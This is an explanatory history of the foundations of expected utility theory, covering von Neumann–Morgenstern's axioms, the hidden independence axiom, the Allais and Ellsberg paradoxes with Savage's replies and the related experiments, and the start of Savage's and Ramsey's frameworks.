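# Foundations of Expected Utility Theory, 1944 to 1965: von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Jeffrey

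## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, 1944 to 1950

Expected utility theory is a theory of choice among options whose outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome is assigned a number for how good it is, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. According to the theory, a rational person takes an option with the highest expected utility available. Ivan Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, gives the example of a five-euro lottery ticket with one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece. If the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and the loss of five euros has a utility of −7, buying the ticket has an expected utility of about −1, so someone for whom not buying has a utility of zero should not buy it.

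It is harder to say where the 60,000 and the −7 come from. Between 1944 and 1965 three books gave related answers: *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage, and *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. All four began with a person's preferences instead of with utilities. They set out conditions on those preferences, called axioms, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. The value of such a proof depends on how much the axioms already assume.

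### Utility before 1944

The rule is much older. Mathematicians of the seventeenth century valued a gamble at its average payoff in money. Daniel Bernoulli objected to this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a paper published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954. He described a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that is equally likely to be worth nothing or 20,000 ducats. The average payoff is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of the money instead. He also assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which means that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. For a man whose whole wealth is 100 ducats, Bernoulli's formula gives the ticket a value of √(100 × 20,100)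 − 100, or about 1,318 ducats. Under the same formula, buying at 9,000 makes sense only for someone who owns at least 49,500.

Averaging utility also dealt with the puzzle of the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives one unit of money if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible endings adds one half to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, though no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. With logarithmic utility, the game has a modest, finite value.

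Most economists from the 1870s to the 1910s accepted Bernoulli's theory with some reservations, as Moscati recounts, but by the early 1940s it had few supporters left because the view of utility had changed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that people's choices were the only secure foundation for judgements of utility. If I choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, my choices show the order of my preferences but not how much more I like tea. On this view, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe my taste just as well as 10, 2 and 1, since both put the drinks in the right order.

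Numbers that show only the order of preferences can't be meaningfully averaged. Suppose I prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and a coin toss decides whether I get tea or milk. If tea, coffee and milk are assigned 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 2 and is exactly as good as coffee. If they are assigned 10, 2 and 1, it averages 5.5 and is far better than coffee. If they are assigned 3, 2.9 and 1, it averages 2 and is worse than coffee.

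Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed more than this, because the theory of games relies on averages. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player with any fixed habit loses to an opponent who notices it, so the safe strategy is to choose a side at random. A randomised strategy has several possible outcomes, each with a probability, so comparing two such strategies requires averaging over their outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that economic life involves chance even when nobody randomises, for instance through the weather in farming.

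For most of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that every player wants money and that money can stand in for satisfaction, an attitude they called "mainly opportunistic". In a few pages of the opening chapter, however, they tried to show that numerical utility requires very few assumptions beyond those the ordinalists already accepted.

### The axioms of the first edition

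A *preference relation* ranks options in pairs by whether one is at least as good as the other for the agent (the person who chooses). A *lottery* is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A *representation theorem* proves that preferences satisfying certain axioms correspond to numbers of a certain form, here expected utilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had the agent rank lotteries as well as plain outcomes. Their own illustration uses the three drinks. A person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that has an equal chance of being filled with tea or milk. The choice provides information that a ranking of the drinks alone could not, and it rules out some of the numberings above. Choosing the coffee is consistent with 3, 2.9 and 1 but not with 10, 2 and 1. This method requires the probabilities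 to be given, and von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be long-run frequencies.

Their axioms concern a collection of things they call "utilities", written u, v, w, with a relation "greater than" for preference and an operation that combines any two of them with probabilities α and 1 − α. In plain words the axioms are these:

- Of any two utilities, either they are equal or one is greater (the authors themselves had doubts about this one), and the ordering is transitive.
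- If v is better than u, then u with some chance of v in its place is better than u alone. Likewise, if v is worse than u, some chance of v in place of u makes things worse.
- If w lies between u and v, then a small enough chance of the better one, with the worse one otherwise, is still worse than w; and a small enough chance of the worse one, with the better one otherwise, is still better than w.
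- The order in which one names the two parts of a combination makes no difference, and neither does carrying out the combination in two steps instead of one, provided the final probabilities are the same.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave these axioms in section 3.6 of the 1944 edition, briefly defended each one, and stated that a numerical utility follows from them. They left out the proof, which they promised to publish in a journal, but instead included it in an appendix to the second edition in 1947. The third edition, published in 1953, corrected misprints and added a preface.

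### The four modern axioms and the one the book left out

Textbooks now usually state the theorem differently. Peter Fishburn and Peter Wakker, both decision theorists, trace the most popular version to a paper by Jensen of 1967 in their history of the subject, *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995). The axioms apply directly to lotteries P, Q and R. Write P ≿ Q for "P is at least as good as Q", P ≻ Q for "P is better than Q" and P ∼ Q for "P and Q are equally good". The expression pP + (1 − p)R stands for the lottery that gives P with probability p and R otherwise, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. In one convenient form the axioms are:

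- Completeness: P ≿ Q or Q ≿ P (or both).
- Transitivity: if P ≿ Q and Q ≿ R, then P ≿ R.
- Continuity: if P ≻ Q ≻ R, then there is a probability p such that pP + (1 − p)R ∼ Q.
- Independence: P ≿ Q if and only if pP + (1 − p)R ≿ pQ + (1 − p)R, for every R and every p.

Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. Someone who would refuse any chance of death, however tiny, for a better dinner violates continuity. Under independence, if I prefer P to Q, I should also prefer the mixture "P if this coin lands heads, R if tails" to "Q if heads, R if tails". The two mixtures differ only if the coin lands heads, and in that case I prefer P.

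The 1944 list has visible counterparts to completeness, transitivity and continuity, but not to independence. The closest conditions are the two about replacing part of u with something better or worse, which Fishburn and Wakker point out are weaker than independence. This gap misled Savage and the economist Milton Friedman, who claimed in print in 1948 that conditions of the weaker kind were enough to yield expected utility. In 1950 another economist, Paul Samuelson, convinced Savage by letter that full independence was necessary.

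The mathematics of the book is nonetheless correct, because its authors assumed independence without stating it. Their "utilities" are neither lotteries nor numbers. The reading that makes sense of the text is that each "utility" is a whole class of equally good lotteries. Suppose that for some agent a cup of coffee is exactly as good as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of milk. Then the coffee and that lottery belong to one class and count as one "utility". Now combine this "utility" half and half with, say, a glass of water. Is the result an even chance of coffee or water, or is it a 35% chance of tea, a 15% chance of milk and a 50% chance of water? For the authors the question cannot arise, since a "utility" combined with another has a single result. But that is to assume that the two lotteries are equally good, and this is the independence axiom for the case of indifference:

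if P ∼ P′, then pP + (1 − p)R ∼ pP′ + (1 − p)R.

The step takes up one sentence of section 3.4.2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that one can combine imagined events with probabilities, and that "therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". They compared this with adding masses in physics, but the comparison does not support the step. Masses can be added because swapping one body for another of equal mass never changes the total, as experiments have firmly established. No experiment had shown the same for equally good lotteries, and from 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais argued that reasonable people break the rule.

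Several people helped make the assumption explicit. In a 1949 paper, Norman Dalkey identified the "utilities" with classes of equally good objects and observed that this reading strictly required a further axiom: if two objects have the same utility, then combining each with the same third object at the same odds yields two objects that also have the same utility. Few people noticed his observation. The first two published statements of independence appeared in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, Jacob Marschak (1950) added independence to three postulates of rational choice already in economists' theory, and showed that a rational person then maximises expected utility. In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash began with assumptions about a single individual before turning to bargaining between two people. These assumptions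 included a general rule that one may substitute equally good lotteries for each other.

Neither Marschak nor Nash claimed to have discovered anything. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Marschak came close to seeing how the axiom was already contained in the book's system but did not quite pin it down, and Nash did not remark on its absence. Marschak was in touch with colleagues who were discussing the condition, but Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) conclude from letters and personal communications that Nash probably reached it alone. Part of their evidence is a 1992 letter to Fishburn, quoted in *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence*, in which Samuelson called Nash "a loner" and said he knew of no influences on him. Samuelson was writing four decades later, so "probably" seems right. No one explained in print where the axiom was hidden in the book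 until the French economist Edmond Malinvaud did so in a 1952 note. In the preface of 1953, von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that their choice of "natural operations" had covered the substance of the "Samuelson-Malinvaud" axiom. They were right, but readers still have to find the assumption in the notation.

### How the proof works

A single example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose an agent prefers tea (A) to coffee (B) and coffee to milk (C), and finds coffee exactly as good as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of milk. The question is whether this agent should prefer an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of milk to an even chance of tea or milk.

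Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, with A best and C worst. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. By continuity, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The utility of B, u(B), is the probability of A in that lottery, here 0.7.

Independence ensures that only one chance of A, with C otherwise, can be as good as B. The number would be useless if a 70% chance and an 80% chance both matched B. These two lotteries share a 70% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. They differ only in the remaining 10%, which gives A in the 80% lottery and C in the other. Since A is better than C, independence makes the 80% lottery better. In general, of two lotteries between A and C, the one with the higher chance of A is better.

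Now take the 80% chance of B, with C otherwise. By independence, the agent may replace B with the lottery that is exactly as good, and the result is exactly as good as the original:

0.8B + 0.2C ∼ 0.8(0.7A + 0.3C) + 0.2C.

The lottery on the right has two stages. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance of A and a 44% chance of C. A 56% chance of A is preferred to a 50% chance of A, so by transitivity the 80% chance of coffee is preferred to the even chance of tea or milk. In the 1944 list, the axiom about two steps allows the multiplication. In the modern version, it follows from the definition of a lottery as a set of outcomes with their final probabilities.

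Calculating expected utility gives the same answer. The 80% chance of B has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56, and the even chance of A or C has an expected utility of 0.5. The two methods agree because substitution turns every lottery, however many outcomes it has, into a lottery between A and C, in which the chance of A is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Ranking lotteries by expected utility therefore means ranking them by that chance. If a set of outcomes has no best or worst member, the same procedure applies between two reference outcomes and then extends to outcomes beyond them.

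Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Independence, for example, holds because mixing P and Q with the same R multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds (1 − p)u(R) to each. Anyone who accepts the expected utility formula for lotteries must therefore also accept independence.

### How far the numbers are fixed

The choice of 1 for tea and 0 for milk was arbitrary, and any other pair would work as long as tea got the higher number. Those two numbers then determine coffee's utility, because coffee must have the same expected utility as the lottery the agent finds equally good: u(B) = 0.7u(A) + 0.3u(C). If tea gets 50 and milk gets 10, coffee must get 38. The 80% chance of coffee is then worth 32.4 and the even chance of tea or milk is worth 30, so the ranking of the two lotteries is unchanged.

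In general, if u represents an agent's preferences in the expected utility form, then so does au + b for any constants a > 0 and b, and no other function does. This change is called a positive linear transformation. Other changes can preserve the order of the drinks but alter the order of the gambles. For example, squaring 1, 0.7 and 0 gives 1, 0.49 and 0. Tea still comes first and milk last, but the 80% chance of coffee now has an expected utility of 0.392, which is lower than the 0.5 for the even chance of tea. Marschak wrote in 1951 that the instruction to maximise expected utility leads to inconsistent results unless all the utility functions used are linear transforms of one another.

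Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with temperature. When people could tell only which of two bodies was warmer, any scale that kept the order was as good as any other. Thermometers narrowed these to scales that differ only in their zero and the size of their degree, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Choices among lotteries restrict utility scales in the same way. Ratios of utility differences are therefore the same on every permissible scale, so the step from milk to coffee is always 70% of the step from milk to tea. Ratios of the utilities themselves depend on the scale, so it is meaningless to call coffee "70% as good as tea"; on the second scale the ratio is 38 to 50.

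### What the numbers do not mean

This agent's choices may reflect caution about risk as well as strength of feeling, and the choices alone don't separate the two. The theorem therefore doesn't show that coffee feels 70% of the way from milk to tea. Suppose coffee feels halfway between milk and tea to Ann, but she is cautious and won't give up a sure coffee for less than a 70% chance of tea. Ben is indifferent to risk as such, and coffee feels 70% of the way up to him. Ann and Ben make the same choices, so they get the same utilities.

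Von Neumann and Morgenstern's wording sometimes left room for the stronger reading. They described the choice between coffee and the chance device as a plausible basis for estimating which of two preferences is greater. But they insisted in a footnote that they had assumed only that a person can say which of two events is preferable, not that the person can directly sense how large a preference is. Economists have argued ever since about whether the result measures the older kind of utility or defines a new one, and Moscati still describes the meaning of the numbers as controversial. I think the footnote is the safer guide because it matches what the proof uses.

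Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves raised a related worry, that a person might enjoy or dislike the mere act of taking a chance. Such a person could value a two-stage draw differently from a single draw with the same final odds, which would violate the axiom about combining in two steps. They acknowledged that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as the thing for which averaging is legitimate, and that a separate utility of gambling could not be formulated without contradiction at that level of theory. John Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, also stressed that the utility of gambling is excluded, and thought that readers had often misinterpreted the utility functions.

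The numbers also do not allow comparisons between people. If Ann and Ben both have a utility of 1 for tea, that is because someone set both scales that way. One could multiply all of Ben's utilities by a thousand without changing any of his choices. Adding Ann's and Ben's utilities, or claiming that Ben would gain more from the last cup, therefore requires an assumption that is not part of the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said twice that they had provided no basis for such comparisons.

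Finally, an agent who satisfies the axioms chooses *as if* maximising expected utility, but need not calculate anything. The proof derives utilities from preferences, so coffee has a utility of 0.7 because of how the agent ranks it against lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that ordinary people conduct their economic affairs "in a sphere of considerable haziness" and do not measure their utilities. They replied that people handle heat and muscular effort in the same hazy way, and physicists still had to measure them.

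## Allais, Ellsberg and the dispute over independence, 1950 to 1961

### The letters of 1950

Between mid-April and early May 1950, Paul Samuelson wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as Moscati recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016). An exchange of letters with Savage, Friedman and Marschak then changed his mind, and by 1952 he was defending expected utility theory in public.

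Samuelson showed Savage that the theorem needs the independence axiom in full strength, and Savage persuaded Samuelson that a reasonable person ought to accept the axiom. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), an essay based on Moscati's work, attributes Samuelson's change of mind to one sentence in one of Savage's letters. Savage wrote that if action II turns out at least as well as action I in every event, and better in some, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I".

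Independence follows. If P is better than Q, a coin toss that gives P on heads and R on tails is better than one that gives Q on heads and R on tails, because its result is better on heads and the same on tails.

Savage's sentence is hard to deny when the consequences are sums of money. But when P, Q and R are themselves lotteries, it is less obvious that improving one part must improve the whole. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1954) replied that a cash prize is much like a lottery ticket, since nobody knows what will become of a person who receives a thousand dollars. This shows that money and tickets differ less than they seem to, but not that a person must value each ticket without regard to the others.

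Fishburn and Wakker give a slightly different account of Samuelson's conversion, in which Savage first persuaded him with an argument about losing bets and Samuelson then found a reason he liked better. Left shoes are worth more to someone who also has right shoes, because the two are used together, but the prizes of a lottery, P and R, are mutually exclusive. Samuelson therefore thought that the presence of R should not alter the value of P, a conclusion Allais would deny.

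### The businessman and the election

Savage introduced his own version of independence with a story. A businessman is thinking of buying a piece of property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. So he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

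Savage made this an axiom about pairs of acts that have the same consequence in some states of the world. Under the *sure-thing principle*, as most authors now use the name, the choice between two such acts does not depend on their consequences in those states. Suppose two bets on a horse race both pay $3 if the first horse wins. Raising both payments to $4 must not change the ranking of the bets.

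Savage's sure-thing principle resembles independence but is stated without probabilities, so the businessman in his example can apply it without knowing the odds on the election. In the early 1950s people often treated the two principles as the same. Allais said he was attacking Savage's principle, although he used lotteries with stated probabilities.

### Paris, May 1952

From 12 to 17 May 1952 the French national research centre, the CNRS, hosted a conference in Paris on the theory of risk. Savage presented his axioms, Samuelson defended independence, and Maurice Allais led a small group of French opponents. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, went through the proceedings and found that the two sides agreed on more than later accounts suggest. Almost nobody except Friedman would defend expected utility as a description of how people actually choose, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant"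 for that purpose. The two sides disagreed about whether a rational person should follow it.

The recorded discussions include an example similar to the Allais paradox, though not the paradox itself, from another Frenchman, Georges Morlat. In his first choice, one option carries a 1% chance of the guillotine, a 49% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000. The other carries a 2% chance of the guillotine, a 48% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of a million. Morlat reported that many reasonable men take the first option. In his second choice, the first option carries a 49% chance of the guillotine, a 1% chance of 1,000 francs and a 50% chance of 2,000, while the second carries a 50% chance of the guillotine and a 50% chance of a million. Here, he reported, the same men take the second option. Yet the two options differ in the same way in both choices. The second replaces a 1%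 chance of 1,000 francs with a 1% chance of death, and a 50% chance of 2,000 francs with a 50% chance of a million.

Allais put questions to Savage privately, outside the conference sessions, and the answers violated Savage's own axioms. Historians generally suppose that the Allais paradox was among those questions. Allais wrote up the paradox that summer in a long memoir. The paradox appeared in print in 1953, in an article in *Econometrica* and in the conference proceedings. Its inclusion in the proceedings led many people to believe later that he had presented it at the conference.

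### The four gambles

The amounts are in millions of francs. The first choice is between A and B:

- A: 100 for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of 100, and nothing otherwise.
- D: a 10% chance of 500, and nothing otherwise.

Allais expected a very prudent person to choose A over B and D over C. If that person maximises expected utility, the choice of A means that

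u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

The choice of D means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

This is the reverse of the result for A, so no utilities fit both choices. With u(0) = 0 and u(500) = 1, u(100) must be above 10/11 for a person to choose A and below 10/11 for the same person to choose D. Caution that leads the person to set a high value on the first 100 million cannot explain both choices, because it favours C over D as well as A over B.

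A lottery with a hundred numbered tickets makes the structure easier to see:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, the last column is the same for both gambles, so by the sure-thing principle it should not affect the choice. Without that column, A is the same as C and B is the same as D.

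The example conflicts with independence itself only if one assumes that a compound lottery, which has another lottery among its prizes, is equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Let L be a lottery that gives 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. On this assumption, B is an 11% chance of L with 100 otherwise, and D is an 11% chance of L with nothing otherwise. Under independence, anyone who prefers 100 for certain to L must then prefer A to B and C to D. Someone who chooses A and D could reject the assumption and keep independence.

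### Allais's rational man

Allais's subject in the 1953 article was the "rational man". He began by saying that expected utility theory fails for the "real man" and that everyone, the Americans included, already agreed. The text therefore supports Mongin's argument that Allais did not mean the paradox as an experimental refutation of the theory, which is how textbooks usually present it.

Allais first gave an abstract definition of rationality. A rational person ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where there are any, and never prefers a gamble to one that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize. These conditions are too weak to yield expected utility. An opponent could object that they leave something out, so Allais added what he called an experimental definition, which relies on how people whom others regard as rational actually choose, and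 he used the paradox in this part of his argument.

Allais gave two reasons why such people might choose A and D. The first is the value of certainty. A guarantees a fortune, which B puts at risk, but neither C nor D guarantees anything, so a prudent person may as well try for the larger prize in D. The second is that chances can complement each other. In A, eleven chances in a hundred of winning 100 million complete a guarantee, because the other 89 chances yield the same sum. In C the other 89 yield nothing, so the same eleven chances do not complete a guarantee.

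The appeal to complementarity directly challenges Samuelson's argument. A person chooses before the draw, while every prize is still possible, and may care about how the possible prizes combine, even though Samuelson was right that nobody collects two prizes from one lottery. Allais objected in Paris that Samuelson was reasoning as if part of the uncertainty had already been resolved.

This makes a good case that a rational person *may* choose A and D. Allais was tempted to go further and conclude that any other choice would be irrational for some people. His two reasons don't establish that, since another careful person could give certainty no special weight.

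### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage answered Allais in 1954, using an example with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. He admitted that he had at first chosen as Allais predicted and that he still felt the attraction of those choices. He then drew up the table of tickets and saw that if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, it would not matter which gamble in either pair he had picked. He therefore considered only the first eleven tickets. Both choices then depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, and he would not. He kept A, switched from D to C, and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

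Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the new total, $2,228.41, seems hardly different. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

As an argument against Allais, Savage's table begs the question. Setting aside tickets 12 to 100 applies the sure-thing principle, as Savage himself said, and Allais held that what those 89 tickets pay affects how much the other eleven matter. The comparison with the radio also assumes something Allais denied, that a guarantee distracts the chooser just as the price of the car distracts the buyer from the price of the radio.

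Savage used his axioms much as people use logic, to look for conflicts among his own preferences, and when he found one he reported which preference he changed. He did not claim to have refuted anyone, and he accepted that the principle could fail this test. He wrote that anyone who still holds both conflicting preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify it.

The economist Ole Hagen raised a more technical objection in 1972. D pays out on ten tickets, which need not be tickets 2 to 11. If they are tickets 91 to 100, the probabilities stay the same, but removing the tickets on which the gambles agree no longer makes the two choices identical. To recover his conclusion, Savage would have to assume that only the probabilities of the prizes matter and that preferences are transitive. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposed recasting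 the whole debate as one about these two assumptions. Allais adopted Hagen's objection in 1979, but it is hard to reconcile with his own definition of rationality, which seems to grant both assumptions. Fishburn and Wakker show that the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent when both assumptions hold and every lottery is available. The real disagreement between Allais and Savage was therefore over whether shared outcomes may matter.

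### What people choose, before and after reflection

Allais began collecting evidence in 1952, when he sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and members of his Paris seminar. He analysed about a hundred replies but did not publish the findings until 1979, reporting that 46% of respondents violated expected utility on the paradox. Mongin points out that Allais did not choose his respondents by any rigorous principle, and that most of the questions were meant to estimate people's utilities. The 46% figure is interesting mainly because the survey was so early.

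Proper experiments began in the 1960s. By 1979 they had found that between 27% and 61% of participants violated independence, with most rates between 27% and 42%. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the 61% rate using much smaller prizes, in Israeli currency. They first asked participants to choose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In the first choice 82% took the certain sum, in the second 83% took the chance of 2,500, and 61% did both.

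The high rate is partly due to the payoffs used. In each choice the average payoffs of the two options differ by only 9, so a small attraction to certainty can tip the first choice without affecting the second. The 61% rate is therefore a poor guide to how common violations are in general. Still, carelessness alone would produce both kinds of violation, B with C as well as A with D, whereas violators across the experiments mostly chose A with D.

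Low rates would not have settled the argument between Allais and Savage, who both cared about choices made on reflection. Several early experimenters tried to study these directly:

- MacCrimmon (1968) gave business people investments whose returns depended on which of 100 balls came out of an urn. Even in this form, which displays the shared outcomes as Savage's table does, about 40% at first chose as Allais predicted. After reading arguments for both sides and talking to the experimenter, they moved towards Savage. The experimenter may have talked them into it.
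- Slovic and Tversky (1974) replaced the interview with a second round of choices, which came after each person had read a case against his or her first ones. In that second round, 17 of 29 people chose as Allais predicted. When a different group rated the arguments first and chose afterwards, they tended to rate Allais's argument higher and then chose as Savage would.
- MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) asked 19 people to mark general rules of choice from 0 to 10. On average the rule of preferring certainty got higher marks than the rules based on expected utility.

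These samples are small and the results conflict. In a 2017 doctoral thesis, Eli singled out participants who met a test of rationality within the experiment. More of them endorsed a rule favouring certainty than endorsed expected utility. Mongin thinks the result needs checking against a wider set of rules. Some careful people do seem to keep Allais's preferences after hearing Savage's argument, and by Savage's own standard they should give up the sure-thing principle.

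Most experiments on the paradox cannot show whether people reject independence or reject the assumption that a compound lottery is equivalent to a simple one. MacCrimmon's urn avoids this problem because the balls are laid out in advance, which leaves no compound lottery to simplify. Many people still violated the sure-thing principle.

### Ellsberg's urn

In Allais's gambles the probabilities are given, and the dispute is about how to use them. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation and a Junior Fellow at Harvard, studied choices in which the probabilities are not given. For such choices, Savage's theory relies on *subjective probability*, a person's degree of belief in an event, inferred from the person's preferences. In *Risk, ambiguity, and the Savage axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described cases in which many people's preferences are not consistent with any subjective probabilities.

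An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the gambles pay in dollars:

| Gamble | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people prefer gamble I to II and gamble IV to III. Gamble I has a known one-third chance of winning, while the chance in II could be anything from zero to two thirds. Gamble IV has a known two-thirds chance, while the chance in III could be anything from one third to certainty.

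Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. All the gambles have the same prize, so the better one must be the one more likely to win. Preferring I to II therefore means r > b, while preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, and changing the utility of money does not remove the contradiction. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. I and II have the same outcome if yellow is drawn, as do III and IV, and the two pairs differ only in what that outcome is, so the principle requires a person who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV as well.

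Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous, as Moscati (2024) recounts in *Ellsberg 1961*. Like Allais, he meant his example to challenge the theory of how people *should* choose. Many of the people he tested kept their preferences after reconsidering them.

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in the same journal issue. His own subjects had also been inclined to violate the axioms, but they conformed once he rearranged the problem in a table, much as Savage had done with Allais's. Raiffa concluded that people need teaching. Ellsberg answered in his doctoral thesis that the rearrangement suppressed significant information. Their dispute largely repeated the earlier one over Allais's problem, except that the issue was now unknown odds instead of certainty.

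Savage never answered Ellsberg in print, but Zappia (2021) examines his letters, which survive at Yale, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*. Ellsberg's article had listed Savage among the deliberate violators, based on a test in February 1958. In March 1962 the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti asked Savage about this charge of inconsistency. Savage did not deny it, and replied that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, but that he found it very difficult to clear his own head on the subject.

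This may not mean much, because few letters between Savage and Ellsberg survive and the two men also talked in person. In May 1962 Savage told the economist William Fellner, another critic, that Ellsberg's ideas were no advance on his own for the normative purpose that interested him. But he did not treat the matter as closed, as he had with Allais. In June 1963 he wrote to Fellner that his assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", though still almost the best he knew how to propose. He wanted his critics to offer a mathematical theory with more realistic assumptions, and neither Ellsberg nor Fellner had one. Zappia suggests that the economist David Schmeidler offered something like this in 1989, eighteen years after Savage's death. Schmeidler's theory keeps independence only for certain groups of acts.

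## Savage and Jeffrey: probability and utility derived from preference, 1954 to 1965

### Choices without stated odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries with given probabilities, but few real choices come with probabilities attached. A cook who wonders whether an egg is rotten has some idea how likely that is but no stated odds, and long-run frequencies are little help with an election that happens once. Savage therefore used subjective probabilities, and he allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different ones. These probabilities are hard to infer from preferences because belief and desire both influence a choice. Someone may turn down a bet on rain because they think rain is unlikely or because they don't care for the prize.

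The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a way to separate belief from desire in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Bradley (2004) reconstructs the method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Ramsey began with a proposition that matters to a person only as a betting device, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers sun to snow, but is indifferent between "sun if heads, snow if tails" and "snow if heads, sun if tails". Her degree of belief in heads must then be one half, since otherwise she would want the sun attached to the likelier side. The coin can now be used to build a scale of value. If sun counts as 1 and snow as 0, anything exactly as good to her as the coin toss between them counts as 0.5, and further tosses halve the intervals again. This scale can then be used to measure her other beliefs. If "sun if the train is late, snow if not" is exactly as good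 to her as something at 0.75, her degree of belief that the train will be late is 0.75. The method presupposes that she maximises expected value, so Bradley reads it as a way to measure belief, not as a defence of that rule.

### Savage's omelet

Savage built his theory on a kind of table that he illustrated with a man finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the man must either use or waste a sixth that lies beside it.

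| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

The columns are *states*, descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant, and any set of states is an *event*. The entries are *consequences*, anything that may happen to the person. Each row is an *act*, which Savage defined as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If the man doesn't know whether one bad egg would spoil the omelet, the answer becomes part of the state, and the table has four columns instead of two. A plan such as "use the bowl, and if that goes wrong take the family to a restaurant" counts as one act, so in principle a chain of decisions can be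 treated as a single choice made now.

Savage's seven postulates concern a person's preferences among acts:

- P1: The person's preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
- P2: The person's preferences obey the sure-thing principle.
- P3: Learning that an event has occurred does not change how the person ranks consequences, unless the person thought the event virtually impossible.
- P4: Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
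- P5: The person prefers at least one consequence to another.
- P6: If one act is better than another, the person can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on any one of them, to anything at all, leaves the preference as it was.
- P7: If an act is no better than any of the consequences another act might have, it is no better than that other act, and the same goes for "no worse".

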